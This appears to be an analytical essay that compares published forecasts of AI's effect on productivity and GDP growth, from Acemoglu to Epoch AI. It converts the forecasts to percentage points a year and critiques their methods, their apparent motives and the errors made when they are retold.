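Acemoglu's forecast is the easiest to test because it is low and presented as an upper bound. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of work within ten years. According to the worker survey, AI already assists with work that would otherwise take about 8 percent of all hours. Multiplying the reported time saving by the 53.5 percent labour share he uses gives a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent, compared with his 0.66 percent for the whole decade. Even if two fifths of the reported savings were not real, the gain would still be slightly above his total. By Furman's more cautious estimate, AI has delivered a little under half of the labour productivity gain that Acemoglu's figure implies. His upper bound will therefore probably prove too low, unless most of the time people say they save produces nothing.

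Penn Wharton's path looks too slow compared with reported time savings. It has AI adding 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 2025, but reported savings rose that year by 0.6 percent of all hours, equivalent to about 0.3 points of TFP. Official data can't show which figure is closer, because the revision to 2025 growth was also 0.3 points.

In Anthropic's scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that people did 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026, and that this share reaches 4 percent by 2030 in the modest case. In the worker survey, people already use AI in 6.3 percent of their hours. The two measures differ, because someone who consults a chatbot during an hour may do only part of that hour's work with it, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the modest case starts too low.

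The higher forecasts are harder to test. Aghion and Bunel's forecast amounts to about 1.2 extra points of labour productivity growth a year. If all of that had already been added to the previous cycle's 1.5 percent, productivity would be growing by about 2.7 percent a year instead of 2.1. But their figure is a ten-year average, and if adoption follows an S-curve, most of the gain would come in the later years. The same applies to the OECD's estimates. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points assumes that the whole economy uses AI, which it does not.

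Goldman Sachs's forecast covers the ten years after about half of businesses have adopted AI, and estimates differ on whether adoption has reached that level. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put adoption at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025, which would mean the ten years have not begun. If the 69 percent reported by executives is right, they have begun, but the extra 1.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth have not appeared. The Census figure is closer to how Goldman Sachs measures adoption, but it gives every small firm the same weight as a large one.

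By 2030 the official data should be enough to rule out Anthropic's extreme case, in which GDP grows by 15 percent in a single year. It will be hard to tell its modest case from no effect, because the two differ by 0.4 percentage points of growth in that year, a third of the revision to growth in the last quarter of 2025.

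## The published figures compared on one scale

Readers cannot rank gains of 0.66 percent, 7 percent and £1 trillion until they are in the same unit, and people who collect forecasts often skip that conversion. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), one of the fullest collections, lists fourteen forecasts as annual excess growth, but some of the figures are for TFP, some for labour productivity and some for GDP. The table below converts most of them, and about a dozen others, to percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

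Several of the figures come from Cunningham's list. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) combine a one-time gain of 18 percent with permanently faster growth. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, simulates an economy with 1.5 extra percentage points a year. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF apply Acemoglu's formula to Europe. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which AI learns to do all work within 20 years. The research group Epoch AI has built a similar model of the whole world.

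Two other sources report expectations rather than calculations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 60 economists, along with AI professionals, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes much bolder predictions from Dario Amodei (who runs Anthropic), Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher) and Sholto Douglas (a researcher at Anthropic).

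The conversions are:

- Labour productivity figures stay as they are.
- TFP figures for the United States go up by a factor of 1/0.57, which allows for firms' matching investment. European ones go up by the conventional 1.5.
- A total for several years becomes a yearly figure by simple division.
- GDP growth rates lose 2 points (3 for the world), roughly the growth to expect without AI. This assumes that hours worked do not change.

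| Forecast | Published figure and conversion | Points a year | Period | Trials in the calculation? | Jobs figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% TFP; ÷ 10 ÷ 0.57 | 0.12 | 10 years | Yes | None |
| Goldman Sachs's own growth forecast, Oct 2023 | Points of US GDP growth; unchanged | 0.1–0.4 | 2027–34 | No | None |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, Sept 2025 | 1.5% TFP; ÷ 10 ÷ 0.57 | 0.26 | 2025–35 | Yes | None |
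| IMF economists on Europe, Apr 2025 | 1% TFP; ÷ 5 × 1.5 | 0.3 | 5 years | Yes | None |
| McKinsey, June 2023 | Unchanged | 0.1–0.6 | To 2040 | No | None |
| ECB forum paper on the euro area, 2024 | 2.9% TFP; ÷ 10 × 1.5 | 0.4 | 10 years | Yes | 5% of jobs at high risk |
| BCG on the UK, June 2026 | Unchanged | 0.3–0.8 | 2027–36 | Partly | None |
| OECD, June 2025 | Unchanged | 0.4–1.3 | 10 years | Yes | None |
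| Karger and colleagues, Mar 2026 | Economists' forecasts, minus their 2.0% for slow AI progress | 0–1.2 | 2025–29 | No | 10 million fewer workers by 2050 if progress is rapid |
| Bontadini and colleagues on the US, Oct 2025 | Unchanged | 1.0 | Long run | No | None |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula, June 2024 | 0.68 points TFP; ÷ 0.57 | 1.2 | 10 years | Yes | None |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | Unchanged | 0.8–1.3 | 10 years | No | None |
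| Goldman Sachs, Mar 2023 | Unchanged | 1.5 | 10 years after half of firms adopt | No | Work equal to 300 million jobs exposed; 6–7% of US workers displaced |
| UK government, from the IMF, Jan 2025 | Unchanged | Up to 1.5 | 10 years, full adoption | Not stated | None |
| BIS, 2024 | An input, not a result; unchanged | 1.5 | 10 years | No | None |
| Anthropic, Nov 2025 and Jan 2026 | Unchanged | 1.8, then 1.0–1.2 | 10 years | No | None |
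| Moll and Imas, Sept 2026 | 4–5% GDP growth; − 2 | 2–3 | 10–15 years | No | None |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, May 2023 | 18% ÷ 10, plus 1 point | 2.8 | 10 years | Assumed 30% gain | 49% of workers could see half their tasks affected |
| Merali, Dec 2025 | 19.9% TFP; ÷ 10 ÷ 0.57 | 3.5 | 10 years | Yes, his own | None |
| Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic, Sept 2026 | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% GDP growth; − 2 | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 | The year 2030 | Partly | Unemployment of 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9% |
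| Amodei, Feb 2026 | 10–15% GDP growth; − 2 | 8–13 | No date | No | Unemployment of 10–20% within five years (said in 2025) |
| Korinek and Suh, Mar 2024 | 18% GDP growth; − 2 | 16 | Full automation in 20 years | No | Full employment, but wages fall 85% |
| Epoch AI, Mar 2025 | 30% world growth; − 3 | 27 | By 2035 | No | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% growth or more; − 2 | 28 or more | The coming decade | No | None |
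| Douglas, 2026 | Yearly doubling; − 2 | 98 | The 2030s | No | None |

The table leaves out the £45 billion for British public services, which is mostly freed time and has no date. It also leaves out the 1.1 percent that Bick and colleagues estimated from their worker survey, because that figure describes the past.

Seven of the 25 rows use trial results in their calculations, and trials play a part in two more. The jobs figures make almost no use of trials, and they variously measure work that AI could do, people displaced, unemployment, or people who leave the workforce. Karger and colleagues' 10 million counts people who leave the workforce. The economists in their study expect 55 percent of adults to be in the workforce in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 59.2 percent if it progresses slowly. That gap of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which the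 researchers round down to 10 million.

### What drives the spread

Among the forecasts up to about 1.3 points a year, the share of work exposed to AI matters most, then adoption, then the gain per task. That was the order in the gap between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel. For the larger estimates that use the same kind of multiplication, the gain per task matters more:

| Forecast | TFP gain relative to Acemoglu's | Due to exposure and adoption | Due to gain per task | Due to labour share |
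|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 times | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic, Nov 2025 | 16 times | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Merali | 30 times | 43% | 55% | 2% |

Adhikari puts the speed-up at 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times in Anthropic's usage data. Merali keeps Acemoglu's exposure figure of 19.9 percent and gets his 43 percent by assuming that firms will use AI in all of the exposed work.

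Multiplying the speedup by the share of work affected does not easily produce double-digit growth. To add 10 points a year for a decade, AI would have to make 62 percent of all work five times as fast, with no bottlenecks. Forecasters who expect that much growth therefore rely on AI speeding up invention, or on firms reinvesting the gains in more and more machines, and these effects outweigh everything else in their models.

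Cunningham thinks the disagreement is mostly about how good AI will get and only slightly about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking each respondent how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what growth they expected in each case. In the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about the level itself for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

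The test is not quite fair to Cunningham, because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so a disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate appears as a disagreement about economics. The survey also contains few people with views like Douglas's. The median AI professional expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year to 2030, the same as the median economist.

### Merali's trial: from 13 models to 20 percent

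*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by the Yale economist Ali Merali, describes an experiment designed to show how much each new generation of models adds, which most trials cannot do because they test only one tool. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, and randomly assigned each of them to work with no AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, participants corrected a junior analyst's inaccurate report on whether to open a textile factory in Greece. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and $30 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or more out of 7.

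Participants finished about 8 percent faster for each year by which their model was newer. To project this onto the economy, Merali starts from the finding that people with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute, not counting bonuses. He extends the 8 percent trend for five years, the middle of the decade, which gives 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75, or 175 percent more output per hour. He then uses Acemoglu's formula without the profitable share:

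0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This confirms the published figure of about 20 percent over ten years, but the extrapolation from the trial to the whole economy is much less well supported than the arithmetic.

Acemoglu's formula takes a saving in labour cost, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but Merali enters a 175 percent gain in output, which is equivalent to a saving of 64 percent. Merali also omits the profitable share, which assumes that firms will use AI in every exposed task. Merali's reason is that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is true, but it leaves out the cost of reorganising the work and the time firms take to do it.

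The 81.3 percent is probably too high as well. People with AI took 143 seconds less than the control group's 1,600, a saving of 9 percent, with a confidence interval from 23 percent less time to 5 percent more. Pay per minute rose much further because it is an average of individual rates, which a few very fast people can raise sharply. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, and with AI one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, they save no time in total, but their average pay per minute rises from $0.50 to $1.64. Merali also divides the gain of 56 cents by 69 cents, which appears to be the rate for a single reference task in his regression. Dividing by the 98 cents that the control group as a whole earned would make the gain 57 percent.

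The yearly trend has a similar problem. Merali codes the people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8 percent is the difference between having AI and not having it, which the 81.3 percent already includes. Among only the people with AI, using a model trained with ten times as much computing power is associated with 6 percent less time, but the p-value is 0.31.

| Version of the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
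|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| Gain in year ten instead of year five | 36% |
| Labour saving (64%) instead of output gain (175%) | 7.2% |
| The same, starting from the 9% time saving | 4.5% |
| The same, with 23% of exposed work worth automating | 1.0% |

The second row supports a higher figure, because a ten-year total should use the gain reached at the end of the ten years. Merali used the midpoint, which made his estimate smaller. His participants also used a plain chat window with few tools, so the trial is weak evidence about today's agents. On tasks that required several steps in other software, AI raised pay per minute by only 18 cents, a difference that chance could easily explain.

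His result on quality deserves more attention than the 20 percent figure. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. Better models may therefore raise output much less than their scores suggest, at least while people make the final edits to work that the models do better.

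### Whether AI speeds up invention

Bontadini and colleagues, who include the economists Carol Corrado and Jonathan Haskel, estimate the effect of AI from investment data and use no trial in their central figure. They divide the economy into an upstream part, which produces software, research, designs and other knowledge, and a downstream part, which uses them. If AI makes the upstream part more productive, the country gains once from producing knowledge more cheaply and again because firms buy more of it:

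extra growth = share × advantage + (share × advantage) ÷ labour's share

The share is upstream output as a fraction of the economy, and the advantage is how much faster productivity grows upstream because of AI. With a share of 15 percent, an advantage of 2.5 points and a labour share of 0.6, the result for the United States is 0.375 + 0.625 = 1 point a year. For Europe, a share of 10 percent and an advantage of 1 point give about 0.3.

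The result depends mostly on the 2.5-point figure. From 2012 to 2017, TFP in US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole. From 2017 to 2024 the lead was 4.7 points, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole 2.6-point increase to generative AI. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that period predates wide use of such tools. Some of the increase may come from older machine learning, cloud computing or the pandemic. The estimates in their full table range from 0.07 to 2 points, and they add that their model does not show how long the gains take to arrive.

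There is a good argument that AI could affect the economy faster than steam did. Steam engine production reached 4 percent of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software production is already about that size in some countries, so a productivity gain there has a larger effect on the economy from the start.

In the double-digit forecasts, the gains also lead to further gains. Moll and Imas accept that this is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to go with the machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, that limit weakens or disappears, and growth can accelerate.

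Moll and Imas doubt that it will happen within 10 to 15 years, because five conditions would all have to hold. Automation would have to be fast and spread through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than shift their money to things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Firms would have to invest in producing the output, and somebody would have to buy it. AI-driven cyberattacks could not destroy too much value. Finally, AI would have to automate research and cause explosive technological progress. Moll and Imas offer 4 to 5 percent GDP growth as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. They don't doubt the technology, and say an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

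It is less certain whether all five conditions are necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent while people still do 70 percent of all work without AI. Little of that growth comes directly from AI's help with research, although the scenario assumes that AI improves very quickly. In Epoch AI's model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Yet Jones and Tonetti, starting from about a third of all work, get a one-time gain of 18 percent. The models differ in how fast firms can add computers and how well the extra output makes up for the work AI cannot do. The statistics so far show little evidence of faster invention. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), US patents per researcher showed no obvious upturn by May, but patents take years to appear.

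Moll has bet money on his view, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. If US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak, Moll and a partner pay $240,000. If not, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others pay $60,000. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so both sides could take it while thinking such growth unlikely.

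### One-time gains, yearly gains and start dates

Estimates of 1 extra point of growth a year can imply very different levels of output after the first decade. Acemoglu, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and Anthropic's conversation study estimate a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. Bontadini and colleagues estimate a rate that continues. An extra point a year makes output 10 percent higher after ten years either way. After thirty years, output is still 10 percent higher if the boost stopped after the first decade, and 35 percent higher if it continued.

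Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combine a one-time gain with faster growth. With 1.5 percent annual growth and no AI, output per hour would be 35 percent higher after twenty years. A one-time gain of 18 percent raises that to 59 percent, and adding 1 percentage point to annual growth raises it further to 93 percent. The 2.8 in the table therefore applies only to their first decade.

Forecasters also disagree about whether to assume that AI will improve. Acemoglu, the OECD team and BCG hold the gain per task fixed, as Anthropic's researchers did in November 2025. Penn Wharton assumes the saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over several decades, and Merali assumes the time per task falls by 8 percent every year. Merali's trend may be shaky, but holding the gain fixed is also an assumption, and the evidence on programmers since 2023 contradicts it.

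The figures all cover ten years, but the ten-year periods start at different times. Acemoglu's decade began in 2024, BCG's begins in 2027, and Goldman's begins when half of businesses use generative AI. If that happens in 2030, Goldman's full gain arrives in 2040, and anyone who subtracts Acemoglu's figure from Goldman's is comparing different decades.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Many of the forecasts at the bottom of the table imply at least a tenfold increase in 15 years if those growth rates last, but few would predict that people will be ten times richer by then.

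### Digits, motives and publishers

Motivated precision means stating a figure more exactly than its inputs allow when the publisher gains from people believing it. Most of the forecasts meet the first half of that definition. The ranges here come from changing only inputs that the forecasters themselves, or the sources they relied on, considered:

| Published figure | Range |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% in total | 0.32–2.5% |
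| Aghion and Bunel: 0.68 points a year | 0.07–1.24 |
| Anthropic, Nov 2025: 1.8 points a year | 0.6–5 |
| Goldman Sachs: 1.5 points a year | 0.3–3.0 |
| Bontadini and colleagues: 1 point a year | 0.07–2.0 |
| Merali: 19.9% in total | 1–36% |

The top of every range is about eight or more times the bottom, so none of the figures is precise enough to justify a second significant digit. Merali overstates the precision most, attributing 56 percent of the yearly improvement to computing power and 44 percent to better methods. The discussion at the end of his paper gives 58 and 42 percent instead. Both splits depend on the estimate with a p-value of 0.31.

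However, extra digits are poor evidence of a motive. Acemoglu, Merali and Penn Wharton give the most digits, and none of them sells AI. Goldman wrote "just under 1½" points, McKinsey gave wide ranges and BCG rounded to a trillion. Unrounded numbers also help outsiders check the answer by multiplying the inputs, which they can't do with a round figure from a private database. The British government's figure of 1,130 working years saved by Copilot fits the definition better, because it came from rough survey answers and appeared in a press release promoting the trial.

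A report's one-sided choices are better evidence of a motive than the digits in its estimate. BCG used the highest figure whenever a source gave a range. Anthropic's researchers picked a cut-off because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8, though the same report lowered that estimate to about 1. Motives can also be non-commercial. Acemoglu left out new tasks partly because of his long-held criticism of the industry.

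The type of publisher predicts the size of the figure only at the extremes. People at AI companies made the boldest predictions, and most public bodies are below 1.5 points. Between these extremes, publishers with a commercial interest in AI don't always give higher figures. McKinsey and BCG, which sell advice on AI, are below Aghion and Bunel, who do not. Academics range from Acemoglu's 0.12 to Korinek and Suh's 16. Korinek was a university economist when he published the 16, and the scenarios he later led at Anthropic start at 0.4.

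Even a clear pattern would not prove bias. People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join an AI company, so employees may have held that belief before they were hired. They also see models that the public has not, which may make them better informed. The publishers also answer different questions. Anthropic's 1.8 is calculated on the assumption that everyone adopts AI, while Acemoglu's 0.12 is calculated on the assumption that few firms find it worthwhile. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ in their starting beliefs rather than in their beliefs about AI. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with the differences within each one. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, paid for both their survey and Merali's trial, and the two studies reached very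 different conclusions about growth.

Comparing the figures one publisher gives different audiences is a better test. Goldman's headline figure was 1.5 percentage points a year, but its growth forecast used 0.1 to 0.4. The bank had respectable reasons for the gap, but only the larger figure became well known.

### What changes in the retelling

The most common mistake is writing percent instead of percentage points. AI Frontiers reports that Goldman Sachs projects AI will add "1.5%" to annual productivity growth, where the bank wrote percentage points. The article compares this with OECD models that "barely break 0.5%", but the OECD figure is for TFP and Goldman's is for labour productivity. For labour productivity, the OECD's 2024 range is 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and its 2025 range reaches 1.3. AI Frontiers also reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates,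 but it divides 18 percent a year by 0.71 percent over ten years. When both are yearly figures, the difference is about 250-fold.

Collections of these figures add errors of their own. Cunningham lists Korinek and Suh's 18 percent as excess growth, but it is the economy's total growth rate. Apollo Academy's table for investors puts the worker survey's 1.1 percent, a one-time gain in level, in a column of percentage points per year. It also lists the OECD's ten-year period as 15 to 20 years, and gives Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's total gain as 5 to 10 percent, although they wrote 18 percent.

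Caveats about time are the easiest to lose. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that firms would profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, which the magazine equates to a GDP increase of 1 or 1.5 percent "in the near term". In his paper the increase takes ten years. If the ten years are left out, his 1.5 percent is easy to mistake for Goldman's 1.5 points a year.

The description of Bank of America's estimate changed within a day. *BofA says you’ll be 10x more productive with AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described 0.1 percent as the result "so far", which sounds like a total. The next morning, Fortune (2026) described the same 0.1 percent as AI's current annual boost to productivity. The bank claimed that this boost could become ten times as large, or about 1 percentage point a year. A worker who became ten times as productive, as the headline says, would produce 900 percent more.
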